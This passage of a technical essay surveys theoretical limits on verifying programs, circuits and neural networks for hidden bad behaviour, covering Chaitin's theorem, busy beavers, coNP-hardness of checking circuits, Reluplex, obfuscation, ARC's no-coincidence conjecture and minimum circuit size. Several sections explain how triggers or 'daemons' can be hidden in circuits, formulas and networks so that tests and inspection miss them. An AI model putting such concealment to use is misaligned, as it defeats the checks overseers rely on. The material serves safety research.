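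If the rest of the search takes another 1,000 bits, and the number one million takes 20, the whole program is 11,020 bits long. But it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would not avoid this, because we could raise the target to match, and doubling the target adds only one bit to the whole program.

We can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to know when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and we can't always tell whether it will halt. Hoyrup notes that a version of K restricted to a language whose programs all halt is computable.

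Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem about what mathematicians can prove. For any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can list, there is a number c such that the theory contains no proof of "K(x) > c" for any string x.

The proof uses a program that searches through proofs instead of strings. The program lists the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that K(x) > c for some x, then prints that x. It needs a fixed amount of code plus roughly log₂ c bits to store c, so for a large enough c it is shorter than c bits. If it found such a proof, it would print x, and K(x) would be less than c. The theory could also prove this by following the program's run step by step. It would then prove both that K(x) is greater than c and that it isn't, so if the theory is consistent, the search never finds such a proof.

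This limit is surprisingly low. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state Turing machine that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive most of their theorems. 17,275 bits are enough to identify this machine, by the count used earlier for five-state machines. A program that searches for proofs about K would be of similar size, so c for ZF is probably a few kilobytes if we measure programs this way.

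Almost all long strings are nevertheless complex. Fewer than 0.1% of million-bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. Monroe (2026) points out in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* that a fixed sound theory can prove only finitely many sufficiently strong claims that a particular string is complex, even though such claims are true of almost all long strings.

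Certifying that an L-bit program is the shortest one that prints x requires a proof that K(x) is greater than L − 1. Chaitin's theorem rules this out once L is greater than c. The same argument applies to any finite specification, because the search could print the table of right answers and then use it to meet the specification.

A proof that shortest programs are always safe would therefore have limited practical use, because engineers could never prove in ZF that a program longer than a few kilobytes is the shortest. A stronger theory would only raise this limit. The limit doesn't apply to smallest circuits, because there are only finitely many smaller circuits to rule out. Chaitin's theorem also allows general results that don't identify a shortest program, like the earlier result that no gate in a smallest circuit gives the same output on every specified input.

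### How hard small programs can be

The busy beaver problem shows how difficult even tiny programs can be to understand. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by checking whether it stops within that many steps.

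The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that it was the longest-running one. In 2024, members of an online collaboration completed the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

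The machines that halt were fairly easy to handle, since a computer can simulate 47 million steps quickly. To show that other machines never halt, Blanchard and colleagues used programs called deciders, each of which works only on certain families of machines. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the machine's starting point, that no step can leave, and that includes no halting configuration. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes it simpler to describe. Like the cautious checker described above, a decider can end without a verdict but never gives a wrong one.

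One of the 13 machines that needed individual proofs settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another runs to almost 7,000 lines. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 unresolved five-state machines to illustrate how hard it would be to contain a superintelligence. By 2024, mathematicians and programmers had settled all of them, although the general problem is undecidable.

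Some six-state machines are still undecided. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 of them on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Contributors have simulated each one for ten trillion steps, and AI systems have helped settle many of the most recent cases.

Antihydra is one of the hardest six-state machines, though 56 bits are enough to identify it. Whether it halts depends on a problem like the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number with three times itself plus one. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it. If we use Antihydra as M in the clocked program, the program behaves safely on every input up to ten trillion bits, more than a terabyte, but nobody knows whether it ever plans.

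Slightly larger machines can encode well-known mathematical questions. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If ZF is consistent, the 748-state machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody can prove this from ZF. Blanchard and colleagues report later versions with 636 states and 432 states, the latter not yet verified. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine whose halting cannot be settled from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF is already too weak to prove the value of BB(20).

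### Single programs and bounded classes

Undecidability applies to a whole class of questions, not to a question about a single program. Whether a particular program ever plans has a definite answer, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which, and a proof about that program can show this.

Such a proof may not exist in a given theory. If ZF is consistent, the clocked program never plans when M is the 748-state machine, but nobody can prove this from ZF. CSER argues that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, as it did for the 748-state machine. But nobody designed Antihydra, which was found in a search through all six-state machines, and training also selects programs that nobody designed. Such cases seem rare among the smallest machines. Only about one in 14 million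 of the five-state machines that Blanchard and colleagues examined needed its own proof.

Whether this argument applies to neural networks depends largely on whether their memory is limited. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends Rice's theorem to machines built from recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier results back in as input. The extension requires networks that can compute anything a Turing machine can. This takes unlimited memory, which no network on a real computer has. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the looser comparison that with neural networks, as with Turing machines, we can mostly only look at inputs and outputs. That limit reflects how little people currently understand about networks, and no theorem shows that it is permanent for a network of fixed size.

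Boolean circuits are a bounded class too. A circuit with 100 input bits always halts and has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so testing them all would reveal every wrong answer and the value of every gate on every input. At a billion inputs per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

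## The cost of checking one given circuit

A circuit with 100 input bits has too many possible inputs to test one by one, but an algorithm might be able to rule out bad behaviour by analysing the circuit's wiring instead. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can do this quickly for all circuits. The wiring can encode a puzzle that must be solved to find out whether the circuit ever misbehaves.

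### A formula in place of the pattern

The trigger circuit flips its output when 20 chosen wires match a pattern, and anyone who finds the gates that detect the pattern can read the pattern from them. A trigger is harder to read if it is a logical formula such as (a OR b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR c OR d), where each bracket, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations. Determining whether some choice of zeros and ones for the variables makes every clause of such a formula true is called the 3-SAT problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

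Suppose a formula has 420 clauses, and its 100 variables are input wires of a correct circuit. Each clause takes two OR gates, and 419 AND gates join the clauses into a single signal. One more AND gate combines this signal with a spare input wire that is zero on every listed input, so the circuit passes training. The three flipping gates from the original trigger bring the addition to 1,263 gates.

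The new circuit gives a wrong answer on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. A quick method for checking circuits would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and P would equal NP. Checking only circuits that have passed training wouldn't be easier, because the new circuit passes whatever the formula is.

Deciding whether a circuit behaves well on every input is in coNP if bad behaviour is quick to recognize, because a single bad input is a short proof that the answer is no. The construction shows that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so it is coNP-complete. No known kind of short proof can establish the safety of every safe circuit.

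Questions about planning are just as hard. Every gate in a circuit computes on every input, so a planner wired into a circuit always runs, and it is more useful to ask whether its answers ever reach the output. Suppose the circuit outputs the planner's answer when the input satisfies the formula, and a safe circuit's answer otherwise. Then the planner's answers reach the output on some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

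None of these is a smallest circuit, and neither is the original trigger circuit, so the hardness result doesn't cover circuits already known to be smallest.

Restricting the kinds of gate in a circuit doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. In a reversible circuit, the output always determines the input. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that determining whether two such circuits compute the same function is still coNP-complete.

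### Rice's theorem for circuits

Rice's theorem covers every nontrivial question about a program's behaviour, but the direct equivalent for circuits, that every such question is hard, is false. For example, whether a circuit outputs one when all its inputs are zero is a nontrivial question, but a single run answers it. Researchers have therefore looked for large families of questions that are all hard.

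Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan found one in 2000. They proved that every nontrivial property that depends only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "none" or "an even number", is at least as hard to check as every NP problem in which a yes-answer has exactly one valid piece of evidence. In the same year, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe extended this to NP problems with a fixed limit on the number of valid pieces of evidence. These families are probably easier than NP as a whole, so the results are weaker than coNP-completeness, but the results apply to many more questions.

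Newer work studies systems that run step by step. A circuit with 20 inputs and 20 outputs can describe such a system by taking the current state as input and producing the next state as output. The system's behaviour is then a graph with 1,048,576 points, one for each state, and an arrow from each state to its successor. The circuit may have only a few hundred gates. *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* (2023) gives the example of a computer network, where someone might have only the source code that each machine runs and want to know how the whole network will behave.

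Geniet, Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2026), in *Complexity lower bounds for succinct binary structures of bounded clique-width with restrictions*, prove that a question about a graph described by a circuit is NP-hard or coNP-hard if it meets two conditions. First, the question can be written in monadic second-order logic, a formal language that can refer to points, arrows and sets of points. "Does some state lead back to itself?" is one such question. Second, among graphs of a fairly simple kind, the answer is yes for infinitely many and no for infinitely many others. These graphs can be assembled from single points with a fixed number of colours, drawing arrows between two pieces according to the points' colours alone.

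The theorem allows several kinds of arrow, which brings it close to questions about safety. For example, one kind can show how the system moves, and another, drawn from a state to itself, can mark that state as bad. The property "no state is bad" then meets the theorem's conditions. Some questions are much harder. According to *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs*, properties that are NP-hard for a graph written out in full become NEXPTIME-hard when a circuit describes the graph. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas P ≠ NP is still a conjecture.

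Geniet and colleagues also show that a promise about the graph can remove the difficulty. If the graph is promised to have either every possible arrow or none, one can tell which by running the circuit once on any two points. Building on reductions from *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025), they prove that under any such promise the question remains at least as hard as evaluating a circuit, unless its answer depends only on the number of points, but evaluating a circuit is quick. This supports the idea of building models with known properties instead of checking arbitrary ones, provided that the promise holds.

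### From circuits to neural networks

These results carry over to neural networks because a network can simulate a circuit. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If a and b are zero or one, then max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) is a OR b. So a network needs only about one unit per gate, and it can contain the same hidden formula.

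Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as 3-SAT. They also built a program that checked 300-unit networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly. There are 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 10⁹⁰, and the program avoided checking almost all of them by splitting into cases only when it had to. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

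Understanding a network can be as hard as verifying it. Interpretability researchers often try to find a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed that many versions of this problem are intractable, and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is enough.

Like the results on circuits, these are worst-case results. Unless P equals NP, no quick method works for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to check.

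### The exponential-time hypothesis

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but a wide range of running times is still possible. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the much stronger exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

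The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states that, for any fixed k, an algorithm can count the solutions of a formula with up to k variables per clause in about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, times a power of the formula's length. For every positive c, the exponent falls below cn once n is large enough, which refutes the hypothesis.

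The ratio of the exponent to n falls extremely slowly, though. If the constant hidden in the O is one, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and is still three quarters of n at 2⁶⁴ variables.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) explains why. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network in which an edge joins every pair of nodes. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for each combination of strings on its edges. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible choices of strings, where each term multiplies one entry from every table. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of sums that take less computation, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats these steps on the smaller network.

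Each further level of this process divides the exponent by about 1.4 but squares the number of nodes the network must have. Ten levels divide the exponent by 32, but they raise a minimum of four nodes to 2²⁰⁴⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The algorithms are therefore useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that one version of OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods, but for general 3-SAT that size is still around 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. He also proved that a class of similar algorithms can't gain anything on general formulas below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants won't make them usable.

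A different approach might be practical. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof within a month of the first announcements. Their proof is simpler, but nobody has turned any of the proofs into a practical algorithm.

### Why circuits gain so little

Even an efficient version of the new algorithm would do little for circuits, because translating a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the standard translation. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, we introduce a variable g for its output and require three clauses:

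- (a OR NOT g)
- (b OR NOT g)
- (NOT a OR NOT b OR g)

These clauses all hold exactly when g equals a AND b. An OR gate takes three similar clauses, and NOT gates need none because a clause can contain negations. A last clause requires the circuit's output to be one. If that output signals bad behaviour, for example by comparing the original circuit with one known to be right, the formula has a solution exactly when some input triggers bad behaviour.

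A circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates, including those for the comparison, becomes a formula with 10,100 variables and 30,001 clauses. For formulas like this, which have few clauses per variable, the new bound in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) is slightly better, at 2^(O(N / √log N)) steps for N variables. If the constant in the exponent is one, that is about 2²⁸⁰⁰ steps. Trying all the inputs takes only 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the circuit, because the inputs determine the value of every gate.

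The new algorithm can beat exhaustive search only if the circuit has very few gates per input. The circuit in the example has 100. If we enlarge the circuit at that ratio and assume a constant of one, the algorithm beats exhaustive search only once √log N exceeds 101, which requires more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ gates.

More powerful gates don't change this much, because the number of variables still grows with the number of gates. Wu and Wang allow AND and OR gates to take any number of inputs, which would normally require a long chain of extra variables. They avoid this by counting some cases with a minus sign so that unwanted terms cancel. A circuit with n inputs and g gates then becomes two formulas with at most n + 3g variables each, and the difference between their numbers of solutions is the exact number of input assignments on which the circuit outputs 1.

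Their purpose was theoretical. They took a problem with a proved minimum solving time and supposed that small circuits could describe its solutions. An algorithm could then guess such a circuit, use the new method to count its errors, and accept it if there were none. This would solve the problem faster than the proved minimum, so the supposition must be false. For infinitely many input lengths m, a circuit that describes the solutions needs at least about m√log m / log log m gates. That is only slightly more than the input length, and the proof holds even though nobody could run the checking method in practice.

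*The Exponential Time Refutation* makes a similar point about other NP problems. The new algorithm doesn't improve on existing ways to find the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

The older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, may replace the one that failed. It allows small savings in the exponent, but it rules out any algorithm that solves all formulas of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results still hold under it, with slightly weaker exponents. A formula of length L becomes a circuit with roughly L gates, so if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can check every circuit of s gates in 2^(s^0.99) steps.

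A formula whose clauses can have any length is a circuit only two layers deep. Even for these formulas, it is still open whether any algorithm can reduce the checking time from 2ⁿ to 2^(0.99n), ignoring a factor that depends on the formula's length. So, as far as anyone knows, checking circuits takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, and the events of October 2026 did little to change that.

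### Circuits made to be unreadable

Hard circuits may still be rare, even given a worst-case result, but cryptographers have studied how to make them on purpose. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it.

They also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator scrambles one of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function, and it succeeds if no efficient procedure can tell which one it scrambled. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai described one that is secure if several well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Its security is still conditional, and *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit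 MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) lists the existence of a secure obfuscator among its assumptions.

If running time doesn't matter, you can perfectly hide how a circuit was designed by replacing it with the smallest circuit that computes the same function, using a fixed rule to break ties. Any two circuits that compute the same function then become the same circuit, so nobody can tell which one it came from. This matters for small models because minimization removes every trace of the original design, including whatever made it easy to read.

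Obfuscation also limits the ways to prove Christiano's conjecture that smallest circuits contain no daemons. The deletion argument works on the trigger circuit because some of its gates never change in training. In a scrambled circuit, every gate may change, leaving nothing to delete. Christiano wrote in *Open question* that the lack of an efficient recipe for shrinking scrambled daemons "rules out most of the obvious strategies".

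This doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that a smaller circuit exists. Scrambling normally adds gates, so the original circuit is smaller, even if nobody can recover it. But a proof can't always work by undoing the scrambling, because a circuit may be tangled without having been scrambled, and then there is no readable original. The proof would have to use a construction that is too slow to carry out, or show that a smaller circuit exists without constructing it.

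The same concern applies to trained networks. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has a more hopeful conjecture, based on an observation by the mathematician Timothy Gowers about why people believe unproved statements. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians expect it to be true because they see no reason for it to be false. Similarly, if a circuit has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, there should be a reason for it, and perhaps a short one.

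The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits with 3n input wires and 3n output wires. The property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 violations. If the outputs were independent, the chance of no violations would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

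The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that reads the circuit together with a piece of advice and meets two conditions. First, for every circuit with the property, some advice of reasonable length makes the algorithm accept. Second, for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The property has the same form as "no input triggers bad behaviour", and nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that exists whenever a property of this form holds. A checker that never wrongly accepted a circuit would supply such evidence, and that would probably make NP equal to coNP, which most researchers doubt. The conjecture avoids this by allowing the checker to make mistakes. It may accept one random circuit in a hundred and any number of circuits built to fool it.

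That makes the conjecture believable but limits its use. Acceptance would be good evidence about a circuit that arose at random and much weaker evidence about one with a carefully disguised trigger. Even if the conjecture is true and the advice exists, there may be no quick way to find it. This may be less of a problem for trained models, because whoever trains a model can watch its structure develop and collect advice along the way.

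The center formulated the conjecture in 2023. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), its researchers wrote that their confidence in their wider agenda rests partly on the conjecture, but that they hadn't worked on it directly for a while. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. The conjecture appears to still be open.

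The center's work has since moved towards estimating how often a model fails. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without needing to observe one first, and then train the model to reduce the estimate.

The trigger circuit shows why reading a circuit's wiring could work better than testing it. Tests would probably miss the 20-bit trigger, but someone who reads the wiring can see that the circuit gives a wrong answer only when 20 wires all match, and that each matches half the time. Multiplying the 20 halves together gives the exact probability of a wrong answer without any test runs.

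The center's "matching sampling principle" generalizes this. It holds that for any computation on random inputs, some method based on the computation's structure estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does. Random sampling's squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. The center's researchers had hoped for a slightly stronger result, and conjectured that a structural method could always keep the corresponding sum finite.

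Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that the stronger version is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which doesn't affect the no-coincidence conjecture. They also found structural methods that achieve the speedup in particular cases, including one that estimates what fraction of assignments satisfy a random formula.

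An engineer sometimes needs to know whether any trigger exists, not just what fraction of inputs are triggers. In the circuit with the hidden formula, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If the 420 clauses were independent, about 4 in 10²⁵ assignments would satisfy them all, or roughly 560,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, but the true number could be zero or one. The difference hardly matters for a model that receives random inputs, since it would almost never receive a trigger, but it matters a great deal if someone who knows the solution can choose the input.

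## Whether the smallest circuit can be found or certified

An engineer who could always find the smallest circuit that fits a set of training examples would not need to search it for added triggers, because a circuit with a removable trigger is never the smallest. Complexity theorists have studied for more than fifty years whether anyone can find smallest circuits quickly. They have strong evidence that nobody can, although the best-known version of the problem has not been proved NP-hard.

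### What the input contains

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a function's full truth table and a number s, whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the function. For n inputs the table has 2ⁿ bits, so a "quick" algorithm for MCSP is quick relative to 2ⁿ.

MCSP is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked efficiently against the function's truth table. For a 100-gate circuit with 20 inputs, checking every input takes about 105 million gate evaluations. Finding the circuit is much harder. By Trevisan's count, describing a 100-gate circuit on 20 inputs takes about 1,681 bits, so trying every description could take 2¹⁶⁸¹ attempts. Donald Knuth worked out the smallest circuit sizes for all 4,294,967,296 functions of five inputs, and none needs more than 12 gates if XOR gates are allowed. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions of six inputs.

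MCSP is a poor model of training, though, because training examples rarely fill a whole truth table. Training corresponds to Partial MCSP, which specifies the correct output for only some inputs. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020), in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*, define the problem's input as a list of examples and a number s. A million 100-bit examples with their answers take 12.6 megabytes. A circuit can always fit the examples by memorizing them, so the hard part is finding a small one.

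Engineers may instead start from a circuit they already have and ask for the smallest one that computes the same function. Even checking a proposed replacement is hard, because deciding whether two circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a smaller circuit exists means deciding whether "there is a smaller circuit such that, for every input, the two agree". That form puts the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP and coNP by letting "there is" and "for every" alternate. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved in 2008 that minimizing a formula, a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other gate, is as hard as any problem in that level. Their theorem doesn't cover circuits in general.

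Finding the smallest circuit that computes the same function as a given one is at least coNP-hard. Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a circuit that outputs one exactly when the formula is true and three extra wires all carry a one. If the formula has no solution, the output is always zero, and a single gate computing x AND NOT x can replace the circuit. If the formula has a solution, the output depends on all three extra wires, which takes at least two gates. Deciding whether one gate is enough therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. With a thousand extra wires, the choice is between one gate and at least 999, so even roughly estimating the smallest size is hard.

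All of these problems would have polynomial-time algorithms if P equalled NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he didn't expect to see the question settled in his lifetime. He also pointed out that the algorithm could be too slow to use even if P equals NP, and that practical solvers could still work well on the cases people care about if P and NP differ.

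### What a quick algorithm would break

The best evidence that MCSP is hard comes from cryptography. A small circuit with a secret key can compute a pseudorandom function, but no efficient procedure without the key can tell the function's outputs from coin tosses. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai observed in 2000 that a fast algorithm for MCSP would break every such function.

Suppose a pseudorandom function takes 100,000 gates to compute. An attacker fixes all but 30 of its input bits and records the output for every setting of those 30, which gives a table of about 1.07 billion bits. Some circuit of at most 100,000 gates computes this table. A table of random bits of the same length almost certainly has no circuit of even eight million gates, because about 391 million bits are enough to describe any circuit that small, so such circuits can compute only a tiny share of the possible tables.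 The attacker can therefore tell the function's table from a random one by using the MCSP algorithm to check whether a circuit of at most 100,000 gates exists.

The attack would still work with an algorithm that only estimated the smallest circuit's size to within a factor of 50, because that algorithm could distinguish 100,000 gates from eight million.

Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no efficient procedure can reverse it on typical outputs. Nearly all encryption depends on such functions. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* that the hardness of computing circuit size follows from the existence of one-way functions by a standard argument. Deriving it from a worst-case assumption such as P ≠ NP has been much harder.

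For short programs, the link with cryptography works in both directions. According to an abstract in ECCC's *Reports tagged with MCSP*, a list from an online archive of complexity theory, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a fixed number of steps, such as the square of the string's length. Unlike K(x), it is computable, because every sufficiently short program can be run for that many steps.

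One direction of the proof resembles the attack on pseudorandom functions. If one-way functions exist, a quick program can stretch a short key into a long string that looks random, but anyone who could compute the string's complexity could tell that it isn't random, because it has a short program. The other direction uses a procedure that takes a program, runs it for the allowed number of steps, and outputs the program's length and whatever it printed. The procedure is quick to compute, but reversing it for a given string and the smallest possible length means finding a shortest program for that string. Roughly speaking, if that is hard for typical strings, the procedure is a one-way function.

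We learn more about typical cases from Liu and Pass's theorem than we could from an NP-hardness proof, which concerns only the worst case. But the typical strings in the theorem are random, and training data are far from random.

### Where NP-hardness is proved

Researchers usually prove a problem NP-hard by giving a reduction, which is a fast procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem, such as 3-SAT, into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. A randomized reduction uses coin tosses and may fail with a small probability. The table shows how the results depend on the input and the kind of circuit.

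| Problem | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest OR of ANDs (DNF) | Full truth table | NP-complete |
| Smallest circuit with several outputs | Full truth table for each output | NP-hard under randomized reductions |
| Partial MCSP | List of examples | NP-hard |
| Partial MCSP | Truth table with blanks | NP-hard under randomized reductions |
| MCSP | Full truth table | In NP; NP-hardness open |
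| Smallest equivalent formula | A formula | Complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Smallest equivalent circuit | A circuit | coNP-hard; in the second level |

Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, reportedly delayed publishing his work because he hoped to include MCSP. His 1973 paper covers six problems, including DNF minimization from a table with blanks.

Ilango and colleagues were the first to prove NP-hardness for full truth tables and unrestricted circuits, but their circuits have several outputs, which can share gates. Sharing can make a circuit much smaller. Each entry of the product of two n-by-n matrices takes on the order of n gates to compute, so computing all n² entries separately takes about n³. Computing them together takes far fewer, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that reduces the exponent from 3 to at most 9/4. The smallest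 circuit that does many tasks can therefore look quite different from a collection of the smallest circuits for each task.

The hardness proof is much simpler for a list of examples, and Ilango and colleagues note that earlier papers in learning theory contained one implicitly. One version starts from set cover, a standard NP-hard problem. In an example of set cover, an agency with 200 interpreters wants the smallest team that speaks 50 languages between them.

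1. Give the circuit 200 input wires, one for each interpreter.
2. For each language, add an example with ones on the wires of the interpreters who speak it and zeros on the rest. The right output is one.
3. Add an example with zeros on every wire. The right output is zero.

If five interpreters cover all the languages, four OR gates joining their wires meet the specification. Conversely, a circuit of four gates can depend on at most five wires. If the interpreters on those wires left a language uncovered, that language's example would have zeros on all five, and the circuit could not distinguish it from the all-zero example. The smallest circuit therefore has exactly one gate fewer than the smallest team has members.

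### How Hirahara's proof works

The interpreter reduction fails if the specification has to be a truth table with blanks, because 200 wires would need a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries. A fast reduction can't write out a table that long, so it has to use very few wires. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) gives a randomized reduction that uses few enough.

His proof hides secrets that only a large enough program can recover. It starts from a set of rules for which groups of people may learn a secret together, chosen so that finding the smallest authorized group is NP-hard. The reduction gives each person a random key of, say, a million bits. To make an example, it picks a secret bit and splits it into shares, one per person, so that any authorized group can reconstruct the bit from its shares and any other group learns nothing about it. The reduction then encrypts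 each share with its owner's key. The encrypted shares are the example's input, and the secret bit is the correct output.

If the smallest authorized group has ten people, a program of about ten million bits can store their ten keys, decrypt their shares and always give the right output. A program of five million bits can't, because random keys don't compress and it can hold the information in only about five of them. It can't distinguish the shares encrypted with the other keys from random bits, and no group of five is authorized, so it can only guess the output. The length of the shortest program that always gives the right output therefore shows roughly how large the smallest authorized group is.

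Hirahara extends this to circuits. A circuit of s gates takes only about s log s bits to write down, so where no short program works, no small circuit can work either. To keep the table short, he starts from many small rules that each involve only a few people, and derives the randomness for each example from a short seed. The final theorem also covers approximation. It is NP-hard to distinguish specifications that a small circuit meets perfectly from those on which every circuit up to a somewhat larger size does barely better than guessing.

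A related theorem concerns lists of examples in which the correct output depends on whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a rule of this kind that fits the examples. But determining whether a substantially shorter program also fits them is NP-hard, even with no limit on that program's running time.

### Why MCSP itself remains open

Nobody appears to have proved that MCSP is NP-hard. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) lists the question as unresolved in March 2026, and Cavalar and colleagues still treat a proof as a goal in July. None of the papers in ECCC's list proves it. OpenAI's collection, which covers 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October 2026, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but has no entry on MCSP.

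The usual plan is to start from the partial version and fill in the blanks so that the smallest circuit's size changes by a known amount. This worked for DNF formulas, and Hirahara expects his theorem to help with general circuits because it leaves a wide gap between the specifications that have small circuits and those that don't.

Cody Murray and Ryan Williams proved in 2015 that a deterministic reduction would imply that EXP and ZPP are different. EXP is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time, and ZPP is the class that a randomized algorithm can answer without error and quickly on average. Almost all complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

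When a formula has no solution, the reduction has to output the truth table of a function that no circuit of size s computes. If s is large, the reduction is a fast way to construct functions that need large circuits, which researchers have sought for decades. If s is always small, trying every small circuit would answer the MCSP question, so the original formula would be easy to solve. This suggests that a deterministic proof that MCSP is NP-hard would also have to show how to construct functions that need large circuits, but it isn't evidence that MCSP is not NP-hard.

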